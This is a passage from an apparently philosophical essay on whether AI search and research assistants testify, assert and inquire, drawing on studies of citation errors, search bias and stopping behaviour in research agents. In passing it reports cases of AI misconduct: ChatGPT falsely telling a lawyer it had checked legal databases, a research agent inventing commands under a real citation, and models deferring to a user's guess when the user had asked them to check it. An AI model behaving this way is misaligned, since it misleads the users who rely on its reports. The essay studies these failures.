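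Iizuka looks instead at how the recipient treats the output. If a user reads that the bridge opened in 1932 and believes it, they are treating the assistant as a testifier, but if they conclude only that a web page probably gives that date, they are treating it as an instrument, like the index of a book. The distinction is useful for retrieval because the same answer can be used in both ways, and a user who treats the assistant as an instrument does not need it to add any support.

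Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much, because naming AI-testimony does not help anyone decide when to rely on it. He recommends reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, as long as the two are alike in relevant ways and no known difference interferes. For example, to decide which of two systems to trust, you can compare their track records and biases, as you would with two experts.

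Bell's method of comparison seems the most practical of these. It works well for judging how accurate an assistant has been, but badly for finding out what a claim is based on, because people who cite a page have usually read it before making the claim, whereas a model may have answered from memory and attached the page afterwards.

### Five ways of judging a source

*On trusting chatbots* considers five ordinary methods people use to decide whether to believe what they read, and argues that chatbots at least partly frustrate all five. Magnus wrote it in 2023 and 2024 about models that answered from memory, so retrieval may restore some of these methods.

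One method is to consider the source's authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot have any, because it produces text without concern for truth and has a model only of what people write. He mentions two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had told one of them that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do. Magnus says that genuine quotation and citation require consulting sources. A retrieval system does consult them, so users can consider the authority of the source it cites. If a date comes from the transport ministry, for example, they can consider the ministry's authority. But retrieval gives the assistant no authority of its own, and the linked page may not support the claim.

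Another method is to judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a model can imitate the prose without the knowledge. Retrieval does not solve this problem and can make it worse, because an assistant may rewrite a crank's rambling page in the same calm prose it uses for an encyclopedia article. This removes a warning sign the user would have noticed in the original.

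Readers can still reject a chatbot's claim because it is implausible. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it named William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as the people behind the label, which is obviously wrong. But he argues that plausibility is not a good reason to accept a chatbot's claim, because the chatbot does not distinguish assertions from guesses. Retrieval helps if the source makes that distinction and the assistant preserves it, for instance by reporting that the society marks its date as uncertain.

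Calibration means testing a source on questions you can already answer before trusting it on others. ChatGPT could explain the well-known argument from inductive risk quite well but gave terrible answers about the closely related but obscure James-Rudner-Douglas thesis. A web search assistant has much the same problem, because each question brings up different pages. Calibration should work better when the assistant always searches the same well-maintained collection, such as a company's handbook. Users can also calibrate the cited source by checking the society's dates for other bridges.

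The remaining method is sampling, or believing only what several sources say. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and that someone who also consults traditional sources doesn't need the chatbot. Retrieval answers this objection well, because a model can find and compare many sources faster than a person can. But the comparison is only useful to the extent that the sources are independent, and a user who reads only the answer relies on the model for all the sampling.

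Of the five, retrieval helps most with authority and sampling, helps with calibration when the collection is fixed, and doesn't help with style. Magnus doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots are never trustworthy. He advises trusting them only for a reason you can explain clearly, and a reader who has checked the ministry's page that a chatbot cites has such a reason.

### People who cite what they read

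A person who looks up the bridge on the society's website and tells a friend that it opened in 1932 is also passing on testimony. If relying on other people's writing were enough to make a model a relay, most teachers, journalists and encyclopedia editors would be relays too. This objection defeats the simple version of the relay argument, but many people may still be relays much of the time, as the paperboy was.

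It is fair to judge people and models by the same test, which is whether they add support for a claim. A historian adds support by rejecting a careless source, explaining a discrepancy or working out a date from a ledger, and a model that does these things equally well adds as much. A student who copies the first date she finds adds none, even though she understands and believes it.

Some critics think that people always offer something more. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) argues that readers want contact with the mind behind the words, which can answer questions, stake its reputation and change its view. The essay also complains that text from models is unsourced, when readers need to trace claims back to the original witnesses. If Bob and Carol both condemn Alice, for example, it matters whether each is only repeating Eve. Working citations largely address the complaint about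 sources. They do not put a mind behind the text, but a mind adds support for a date only if it has further evidence or does some checking.

Unlike a search assistant, people can offer their own memories of an event as evidence. A woman who crossed Varrow Bridge on its first day can cite the society's page and add what she remembers. The assistant has never seen the bridge, so anything it adds to the page must come from other documents, its training, or reasoning about both.

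## Whether a model asserts what it says with a citation

Someone who tells a friend that Varrow Bridge opened in 1932 vouches for the year, but a paperboy who passes on a message vouches only for repeating it accurately. A search assistant could resemble either one, depending partly on whether it can assert, and so vouch for, anything.

### What asserting adds to a sentence

People often say things without asserting them. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives the example of someone saying "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. Ants that happened to form the same words in the sand would not be asserting them either.

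Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, divides a speaker's answerability for an assertion into two responsibilities. Accountability means that other people may criticise the speaker if the claim is false. Discursive responsibility means that the speaker has to respond to fair challenges such as "Is that true?", whether by giving reasons, deferring to someone whose testimony they relied on, or taking the claim back. A guess commits the speaker to less. If you say "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" and someone asks whether it is true, you can reply that you don't know. You could not dismiss the question so easily if you had said flatly that he kissed her.

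A norm of assertion is a rule about when a speaker may assert something. Under the knowledge norm, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* surveys, you should assert only what you know. The chapter *Norms of Assertion* argues that the usual evidence for this view favours a justification norm instead, under which you should assert only what you have good reason to believe.

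The two norms differ when a careful source is wrong. Suppose the history society mistyped 1934 as 1932, and a person who trusts its page says "1932". She has good reason to believe the date but does not know it, because it is false. She has therefore broken the knowledge norm, though with an excuse, but not the justification norm. The norms also differ in the case of Stella, the creationist teacher, who seems right to teach evolution although she neither believes nor knows it.

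Like Stella, a language model may say things without believing them. If models have no beliefs, any assertion by a model would break the knowledge norm, because knowledge depends on belief. A norm that requires only good reasons could permit some of these assertions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion* notes that many philosophers drop the assumption that there is only one norm. But a lie breaks every plausible norm and is still an assertion, so a model could also break the norms and still assert, provided that they apply to it.

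### Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that the norms do not apply to language models in the required way.

1. An entity can assert only if its outputs have a descriptive function, meaning that they are supposed to be true or informative.
2. Assertion is a social practice with norms, so an entity can assert only if the agents it deals with can sanction it.
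3. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs are supposed only to be probable.
4. A model that developers have tuned for correctness, or for groundedness (agreement with its sources), may meet the first requirement but fails the second.
5. So neither kind of model can assert.

An output's function is what it is for, which can differ from what it happens to do. Williams and Bayne argue that people keep using chatbots because the outputs are informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. This supports the idea that tuned models have a descriptive function.

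Butlin and Viebahn's argument depends mostly on the requirement that a speaker can be sanctioned. As Williams and Bayne explain it, this requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to their judgments. Butlin and Viebahn think that models fail the last condition. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people press a button enough times to report bad readings. People track its accuracy and it responds, but it seems wrong to say that they have sanctioned it. Losing credibility would probably be bad for a system only if the system were conscious or cared about something, and Butlin and Viebahn saw little reason to think that the models of the time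 met either condition.

The requirement is that the speaker be the kind of thing people can sanction, even if they don't know who the speaker is. An anonymous letter can therefore contain assertions, because people could sanction the writer if they found her. They could not sanction the thermometer, even though they know where it is.

Citing sources can help a model meet the first requirement, but only through training. Prompting an untuned model to print document numbers makes its output look well referenced but doesn't give it the function of being true. Training a model with a reward for supported citations, as was done with DR Tulu, does more to meet the requirement. But the reward is for agreeing with the cited page, whether or not the page is right, so the model's outputs may have the function of describing documents rather than the world. Such a model is closer to being able to assert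 "the page gives 1932" than "the bridge opened in 1932".

Citations do not help a model meet the requirement about sanctions. They make its credibility easier to track, because users can open the links and developers can train the model on the citations that fail. But the thermometer could already be checked and corrected. A link gives the model nothing to lose, though it may lead the user to someone with a reputation at stake, such as the society's archivist.

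Perhaps, then, somebody else asserts through the model. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. In an example from Philip Nickel, a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, and although she does the talking, he is responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne point out that a chatbot usually has nobody in the father's role. The history society never asked the assistant to speak for it, and the developer does not know what the answer will be. An organisation could endorse all of a system's outputs in advance, as a police department might with software that issues traffic fines, but few general assistants work this way. (Whether a company is legally liable for an answer is a separate question.)

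Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem with treating a search assistant as a proxy. A proxy who reads out a script only conveys another person's assertion, but one who chooses the words makes her own assertions about what that person believes, and so needs the capacities of an ordinary speaker. A search assistant that selects and rewords its sources looks more like the second kind, so calling it a proxy still leaves open whether it has those capacities.

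### Partial, pretended and plural assertion

Williams and Bayne think a flat denial that chatbots assert anything overlooks their ability to switch between stating, asking, joking and quoting, and to defend, explain and retract what they have said. They therefore call chatbots proto-asserters and compare them to toddlers. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when you ask what she did today only partly understands her words, has a limited grasp of other minds, and loses little by being unreliable, so she is still on the way to becoming a full asserter. Chatbots have a different mixture of the same features. For example, researchers have found patterns in models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true, so the patterns work somewhat like beliefs.

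The self-calibrating thermometer is a problem for this view because it meets two of the three conditions for being sanctioned. It might therefore count as a proto-asserter too, which would make the category trivial. Williams and Bayne reply that it lacks nearly everything else, since it cannot defend a reading or switch to another kind of speech. A model that cites its sources seems closer to asserting, because it offers a reason before anyone asks. But the ability to produce a citation is weak evidence that a model can give its own reasons, because in the small models that Abbas and colleagues tested, claims from memory had citations about as often as claims from the text.

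Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, notes that most theories of meaning imply that chatbot output is literally meaningless, because they require a speaker with intentions, a speaker who follows conventions, or the right causal links between words and things. Yet people plainly learn from chatbots. Mallory explains this by arguing that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. Such games can convey real information. If someone tells you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is.

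Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like calculators, except that chatbots are better props for the game. Mallory can reply that the theory is about meaning, not reliability, so some systems can still deserve far more trust than others. The theory also covers only the chatbots that existed in 2023. On Mallory's view, a citation lets the user leave the game, because the society's page is ordinary writing by people who meant what they wrote.

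Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that models cannot assert, because assertion, as he defines it, passes on knowledge in a way that depends on cooperation, and models are not cooperative speakers. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to take proper account of what the listener wants from the conversation and to act accordingly, usually by getting things right for her. Respect within a joint project creates a duty to return it, because otherwise one party takes advantage of the other. So if a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it respect too. Almotahari holds that users owe models no such respect, and concludes that models are not cooperative speakers.

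Almotahari uses a dilemma to answer the objection that models make "quasi-assertions", which pass on knowledge equally well without the attitudes behind human speech. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models cannot do it, and if it does not, it is a fundamentally different way of passing on knowledge. This answers the objection well, but the argument is weaker where it moves from what users owe a model to what the model can do. Someone who thinks assistants adjust their answers to users' goals could instead conclude that such cooperation does not always create a duty to cooperate in return.

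People treat chatbots as speakers. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that users argue with chatbots, accept their retractions and get frustrated when they are evasive, but don't treat thermometers this way. Petruzella argues that people who rely on chatbots like this commit themselves to evaluating the chatbots' statements consistently. But this argument is about how people treat the outputs, and it leaves open what the outputs are.

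The disagreement may persist because philosophers require different things of an assertion. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili suggests that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, so models assert in one sense and not in another. This explains why people have conflicting intuitions, which a single yes or no would not. It also seems the most useful view of cited answers, because a citation helps a model meet one of Marsili's two responsibilities, responding to a challenge, but does nothing to meet the other, being accountable.

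### A flat claim, a cited claim and a report

A user who repeats a model's answer to someone else asserts it, whether or not the model does, and her wording determines what she commits herself to. Suppose the society's page gives 1932 as the year Varrow Bridge opened, but a county record gives 1931. The table compares three ways she could pass on the model's answer.

| Sentence | What the speaker presents as true | If the record gives 1931 but is wrong | If the bridge did open in 1931 but the record does not give that year |
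|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931" | The bridge opened in 1931 | False | True |
| "It opened in 1931", with a link to the record | The bridge opened in 1931, and the record supports this | False, though the citation is correct | True, but the citation is wrong |
| "According to the county record, it opened in 1931" | The record gives 1931 | True | False |

A speaker who makes the flat claim has to defend the year if someone challenges it. If she adds the link, she has already deferred to a source, which is one of the responses Marsili allows. But she is still making the claim, so if the record is wrong, she has said something false, although she may have what the philosopher C. S. Peirce called "a definite and sufficient excuse". A speaker who gives only the report can meet a challenge by producing the record. But someone who asked when the bridge opened will take the report as an answer,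 so if she knows the record is unreliable, she should say so to avoid misleading them.

Assistants often state a claim flatly and cite a source when their evidence supports only a report of what is in the source. If a sentence passes the "according to" test of attribution, an assistant can safely present it as a report, but stating it flatly also requires the source to be right. Suppose an assistant reads records correctly 99% of the time, and the county's records are right about opening dates 90% of the time. The report is then true 99% of the time, and the flat claim only about 89%. If good reason to believe something means being at least 95% sure of it, the assistant should give the report instead of the flat claim.

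Turning an attributed statement into a flat claim also removes information that a reader may need later. "The county record gives 1931" and "the society gives 1932" can both be true, and together they show that the sources disagree. Without the sources, the two sentences contradict each other, and whoever summarises them may drop one. In a deep research system, this can happen before anyone sees the final report, when a subordinate model condenses its findings for the lead model. If the county later corrects the year, a reader who has only "it opened in 1931" cannot tell that the correction affects that claim.

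Flat claims are still useful, for example when several independent sources agree. "It opened in 1931" then conveys that the evidence is good enough to settle the matter, whereas a list of reports would leave the reader to work that out. Rewriting reports as a flat claim is a mistake when nobody has judged whether the evidence is good enough.

### Certificates for high-stakes claims

In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) proposes a rule for making that judgment where mistakes do serious harm, as in elections, medical triage and welfare decisions. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that other people can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only once someone has proved it.

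A certificate sets out the claim and the evidence for it, along with the assumptions, the scope, the date and the origin of the evidence. In the simplest version, the system also calculates how strongly the public record supports the claim, as a range from $\ell$ to $u$. It compares this range with a threshold $\tau$, which an outside authority or a regulated policy sets:

$$\text{status}=\begin{cases}\text{Asserted} & \text{if } \ell\ge\tau\\ \text{Denied} & \text{if } u<\tau\\ \text{Undetermined} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

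Jülich imagines a chatbot that citizens ask whether a minister was corrupt in leasing out oil reserves. The threshold for asserting the claim is 0.7. While the record contains only press reports and leaked documents, the score ranges from 0.42 to 0.81, so the status is Undetermined. An ordinary system might have calculated a single score of 0.73 and called corruption likely. Once a committee publishes internal correspondence and sworn testimony, the range becomes 0.76 to 0.84 and the status can change to Asserted. Jülich then wants the chatbot to report that the record, as of a given date and under a stated standard, warrants saying the minister was corrupt, rather than reply "Yes, the minister was corrupt."

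When the system answers "Undetermined", it must also give a reason. The evidence may be too thin, the question may fall outside the system's scope, the range may straddle the threshold, or the computing budget may have run out. Jülich proves that a system that always answered yes or no, with a valid certificate each time, would amount to a method for settling every question in its scope. If no such method exists, a system limited to yes or no must sometimes give a verdict it cannot justify.

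His rule for denial needs more care. If the range were 0.5 to 0.6, the status would be Denied, but this would show only that the record does not warrant the accusation, not that the minister is innocent. Many users would miss the difference. A second, much lower threshold for denial would help, with Undetermined covering everything between the two thresholds.

Jülich acknowledges other drawbacks. The ranges for large models are often too wide to settle anything, and users who keep getting "Undetermined" may go back to less careful systems. A supplier could also avoid difficult questions by declaring a narrow scope.

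A citation that is correct but unfaithful would pass this test. Suppose a fire service asks whether a ten-ton engine may legally cross Varrow Bridge. The model remembers the 12-ton limit from training and drafts a "yes". A search then finds the statute, which gives the same limit. Jülich's certificate for a retrieved document identifies it, gives the exact excerpt and its location, and records where the document came from. These details are all in order, so the system may assert the claim. The certificate does not record why the model drafted the claim. In Jülich's practical design, an ordinary model writes the draft and a separate program checks the claims in it.

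This is mostly harmless for the fire service, because the crew needs to know whether the statute permits the crossing, and the certificate shows that it does. The check also means that the system's answer can be based on the statute even though the model's draft was not, since the program would have withheld the "yes" if the statute had set a limit of eight tons. In Marsili's terms, the certificate is a good response to "Is that true?" but not to "What makes you think that?"

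The draft can still do harm if it influences the search. A model that looks for documents to match its "yes" may never retrieve a later amendment that lowered the limit, and a certificate for the old statute could then look sound. The operator could guard against this by requiring each certificate to list the searches and any contrary documents they found. Jülich's basic list of contents does not include these. Memory can also affect the check if another language model scores the evidence. An auditor could test for this by changing the limit in a copy of the statute and seeing whether the status changes.

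## Whether research agents inquire

A model that selects and reconciles sources and draws inferences from them might be inquiring, or it might be following a fixed procedure that hardly counts as inquiry. Deep research systems record their plans, searches, page visits and drafts, so researchers can check which they are doing.

### The marks of inquiry

Friedman (2020) describes an ordinary inquiry in *Zetetic Epistemology*. Walking past some boats, she wonders why so many of their names begin with "S.S.", but doesn't look into it. A week later she wins a boat, searches online and learns that the letters stand for "steam screw", a kind of steamship. Her boat is a canoe, so she decides not to use the prefix in its name. She opens a question, later begins to investigate it, and then settles it.

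Epistemologists have written mostly about the last stage of inquiry, deciding whether the evidence is good enough to believe an answer. Friedman wants norms for the whole process, including strategy. For example, if you are in your living room and want to know whether the stove is on, you should walk to the kitchen rather than drive to the office and phone a neighbour who has your key.

On her account, a question is open for you when you have a questioning attitude towards it, such as curiosity, and this involves suspending judgment about the answer. Critics have offered cases of people who seem to inquire without being neutral about the answer, but Flamini finds it debatable whether the leading cases succeed, in *On Interrogative Inquiries Without Suspended Judgement and Doxastic Neutrality*. Suspending judgment is also not enough for inquiry. *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions*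 (2019) argues that someone can find the available evidence insufficient and still decide not to look into the matter. Similarly, an assistant that only replies "I don't know" is not inquiring.

Good inquirers also look for evidence against the answer they favour. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Many guess "even numbers going up by two" and test only triples that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12, so they never find out that any rising sequence would do. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses this kind of task to study bias in how models choose what evidence to collect, rather than in how they interpret evidence they are given.

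The table turns these ideas into things an observer could look for in an agent's record.

| Mark of inquiry | What the record should contain | Example: when Varrow Bridge opened |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the question open | Rival answers, and a list of what is unresolved | 1932 and 1934 both remain candidates after the first page |
| Seeking what would settle it | Searches whose possible results favour different answers | A search for newspaper reports of the ceremony |
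| Seeking evidence against the favoured answer | Opposing pages that the agent finds and opens | An agent that leans towards 1932 opens the 1934 newspaper |
| Stopping for a good reason | A stop that depends on the evidence collected | The agent stops once the toll ledger explains both dates |

Some developers already build these marks into their systems. In *Explore Before Committing* (2026), the output format requires either a final answer with a reason for rejecting each rival, or a request for more search that lists the unresolved conditions. The system in *Don't Stop Early* (2026) defines what would count as sufficient evidence before each research step begins. The prompt in *FALCA* (2026) tells the agent that candidate answers should have survived "direct falsification" before it finishes. But a model can write these entries without doing the work they describe, so they count as marks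 of inquiry only if its searches support them.

### How a deep research system divides the work

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* examines Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, which held the top three places among open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench. All three divide the work in roughly the same way.

1. A planner turns the user's request into an outline and a set of tasks. In some systems the orchestrator does this itself.
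2. A searcher reduces the pages that a search engine finds to excerpts or short summaries.
3. A researcher works from the searcher's output on one part of the request, and writes notes with citations.
4. An orchestrator hands out the tasks, assembles the notes into a report and edits it.

MS-Agent also has a reporter, which drafts the report one chapter at a time. A system can use different models for different roles. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as planner and orchestrator but a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B, as researcher. TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout.

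MS-Agent's orchestrator writes its plan before the system has searched for anything, and TrajectoryKit splits the question into subtasks before it retrieves a page. Such plans can draw only on the user's words and the model's memory. Planning first can be reasonable, as when a historian lists what she needs to find out before she visits the archive, but a plan can also assume answers that haven't been checked. A chapter heading like "Why Varrow Bridge opened two years late" presupposes a delay. Researchers given that heading will look for causes of a delay, and the report will probably describe some. An early plan therefore shows which questions the system started with, but not whether it stayed open to different answers. That depends on what happened to the plan afterwards. If the ledger shows that traffic crossed on schedule in 1932, the system should drop the heading.

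A plan can also leave out important questions. Oxford HAI Lab's *The Inquiry Complex* describes a possible standard for completeness, the set of questions that a community of truth-seekers agrees anyone with a serious view on the central question has to address. The community can agree on this set even when nobody agrees on the answer to the central question, so a developer could use it to find gaps in a planner's outline on unsettled topics.

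### Where the errors enter

Information can change each time one component hands it to another. To find out where, the researchers behind *Who is the Agent to Blame?* ran the three systems on 20 tasks and sampled between 110 and 200 outputs from each component, mostly single sentences. They compared each sentence with what that component had received, instead of with the original web pages. A judge model sorted the mistakes into four types:

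- **Hallucination:** the input does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the input supports the sentence, but only with the help of material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the input had citations, but the sentence has none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence cites some of the sources it needs and omits others.

The judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so small differences between components mean little. The table shows the share of sampled outputs that contain a mistake.

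| Component | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied excerpts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Copied excerpts and summaries of a single document were the most reliable. AI-Q's high rate for summaries comes from a search service that summarises all the pages it returns for a query at once. AI-Q's researcher did worse than every other component except TrajectoryKit's orchestrator, and 79% of the researcher's mistakes were hallucinations. The small model is a likely cause, but the comparison cannot separate the model's effect from the role's.

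The study also traced errors in the final reports to the components that made them. In AI-Q, 84.7% were traced to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because much of what a researcher writes never reaches the report, and partly because the tracing method works backwards from the report and stops at the first component it finds to have made a mistake. If the researcher invented a fact and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the error entirely to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore the share of errors for which the orchestrator made the last mistake, and there may have been earlier ones. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations.

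The orchestrator passes on some of the researcher's fabrications. In one case, AI-Q's researcher made up a procedure for scheduling capacity on a Google cloud service, including commands that do not appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator summarized the procedure more vaguely and kept the citation. The summary matched the researcher's notes, but its vagueness made the fabrication harder to spot.

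The component that decides the answer has therefore often not read the pages the answer is supposed to rest on. The head of a research team also relies on assistants' notes, but a good one checks the source when a note looks odd. When the researchers replaced the notes that AI-Q's orchestrator received with excerpts from the cited pages, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 tasks. A one-sentence instruction to avoid uncited information raised the share by about as much. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

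### Looking for evidence against an answer

A faithful report can still come from a one-sided search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on small collections of invented documents, so the models could not answer from memory. In one experiment, a model had to find out who wrote a fictional set of tables, and the collection contained documents supporting the right candidate and documents supporting a wrong one. In some runs, the user said they thought the wrong candidate was the author but were unsure, and asked the model to check.

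Three Claude models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) were no less accurate after this suggestion. Six other models were less accurate, and the table shows by how many percentage points. It also shows how much less often they found, and opened, at least one document that opposed the suggestion. Too many of the tenth model's responses were missing for a fair comparison.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in finding opposing documents | Fall in opening them |
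|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the opposing documents. This may be partly because the search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the suggested name would bring up documents that mention it. Qwen3-Next usually found the opposing documents but often didn't open them. The other three models usually opened them and still gave more wrong answers, so opening an opposing document is weak evidence of inquiry unless the document can change the answer.

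Telling a model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis had mixed results. It raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points with almost no change in the documents the model opened. Given the same instruction, MiniMax opened opposing documents 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

These models may have been deferring to the user rather than defending a view of their own. When they had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Deference is still a failure here, because the user had asked for a check.

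Xiao and Yu also tested whether models abandon an unproductive line of search. They began some runs with a record of ten steps along a false trail, and others with ten irrelevant steps of similar length. Qwen3-Next moved to the productive trail in 87% of runs after the irrelevant steps, but in only 23.5% after the false trail. For seven other models the difference was between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points, so most of them left the false trail fairly easily.

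Revising a conclusion is harder once other work depends on it. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) measured how often a research agent's later evidence undermined an intermediate conclusion it had already accepted. With GPT-4o, now an old model, this happened to 31.7% of accepted conclusions. The rate was 24.0% when the agent started from the most plausible of five rival hypotheses and 46.4% when it started from the least plausible.

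Changing one's mind is part of inquiry, so these figures are not entirely bad. The harm comes from work the agent has already based on a conclusion it later abandons. An agent that settles on 1932 may plan a chapter on the economy of that year and keep the chapter even after finding the 1934 newspaper. Abaskohi and colleagues' system tracks which plans and drafts depend on each conclusion, blocks risky conclusions, and withdraws the dependent material if a conclusion fails. It reduced the 31.7% figure to 13.1%.

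### Stopping too late and too early

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested what agents do when a source stops being useful. They rigged a search tool to return paragraphs about something else, and asked each agent, in a side conversation that did not affect the search, whether the latest result was useful. The agents called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

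An agent might also stop at a sensible moment for a bad reason, such as having counted its steps. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step after different histories:

$$\Delta=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{all results useless})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

$\Delta$ is positive for an agent that gives up on a source as useless results accumulate, and zero for one that only counts steps. The four open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02. A negative score can be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful has grounds to answer, but none of the four showed the expected response to a run of failures. The smaller models mostly answered on the eighth action when the prompt stated a limit of eight, and waited for the sixteenth when the limit doubled. $\Delta$ became clearly positive in every open model (0.33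 to 0.37) only when software forced an answer after five useless results. Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, without being told to.

The open models often wrote in their reasoning that a result was useless, and these remarks agreed with their side-conversation verdicts 87% to 96% of the time. But after five such remarks in a row, the three smaller models answered on at most 0.4% of questions, and the largest on 6%. Their stated reasoning therefore reflected the quality of the evidence accurately but was a very poor predictor of what they did next.

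Agents can also stop too soon. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents on shopping for the best product that meets a user's needs. The agents often stated that they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs. On the hardest tasks, in all 50 of its failed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought an acceptable product when a better one was further down the list. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) presents SeekBench, a benchmark used to score 28,493 records of searches for factual answers. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a SeekBench result that agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of cases.

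Both failures could come from a habit of searching until something looks like an answer and then stopping. An agent with this habit would search a broken source for too long and accept a plausible result too quickly. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the research agent in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), which tended to settle on the first defensible mechanism it found until an outside program made it continue. In one run, the extra search ended with the same answer, which now had better support because the alternatives had failed. The model alone would have stopped earlier, so the persistence in that case was a property of the whole system.

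### Producing evidence instead of reading it

All the agents described so far searched for things that somebody had already written. Friedman quotes the astronomer John Herschel, who in 1831 contrasted observing with experimenting. In observation, he wrote, "we sit still and listen to a tale", while in experiment "we cross-examine our witness". Herschel thought the difference was one of degree. Searching falls between the two, because an agent chooses which pages to consult but cannot use a page to answer a question that its author never considered.

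Agents that run experiments can obtain results that nobody has reported. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from them, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) carries it out, and the model uses the results to design the next one. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The main score is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a result divided by the time the model needed, so a model that needs 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best attempt on each problem from a group of 24 recruited experts.

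Unlike the history society's date, an experimental result does not depend on anyone's word. If a change to the training data lowers a model's error, the measured error would have been different had the change not worked, whatever people had written about it. The tested model can read the measurements directly while an experiment runs, but it never sees the code, so it still has to take the coding agent's word that the experiment was the one it asked for. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the coding agent's job as well as its own. It scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it relied on the coding agent, so depending on another agent's reports did no measurable harm.

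An agent can produce evidence and still weigh it badly. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Suppose a useful change appears to help in 80% of runs, and a useless one appears to help in 40% by chance. One good result then gives a likelihood ratio of only 2 in favor of the change being useful. The ratio rises to 8 if three independent runs all give good results.

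Some of the behaviour did resemble careful inquiry. In a version that kept Claude Opus 5.0 thinking while its experiments ran, the model often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. An observer can compare these commitments with what the model did next.

A computer-checked proof reduces the reliance on testimony even further. The agent writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the stated rules. Nobody has to trust the agent, or any mathematician, that the steps are valid. People still have to trust the checking program and its rules, and someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, because the agent could write a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

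Neither method suits every question. An agent with sensors on Varrow Bridge could test how far the deck bends under a ten-ton lorry. But it can't repeat the bridge's opening, so to find out what year that happened, it has to rely on what people wrote and on records like the toll ledger.

### Whether inquiry needs curiosity

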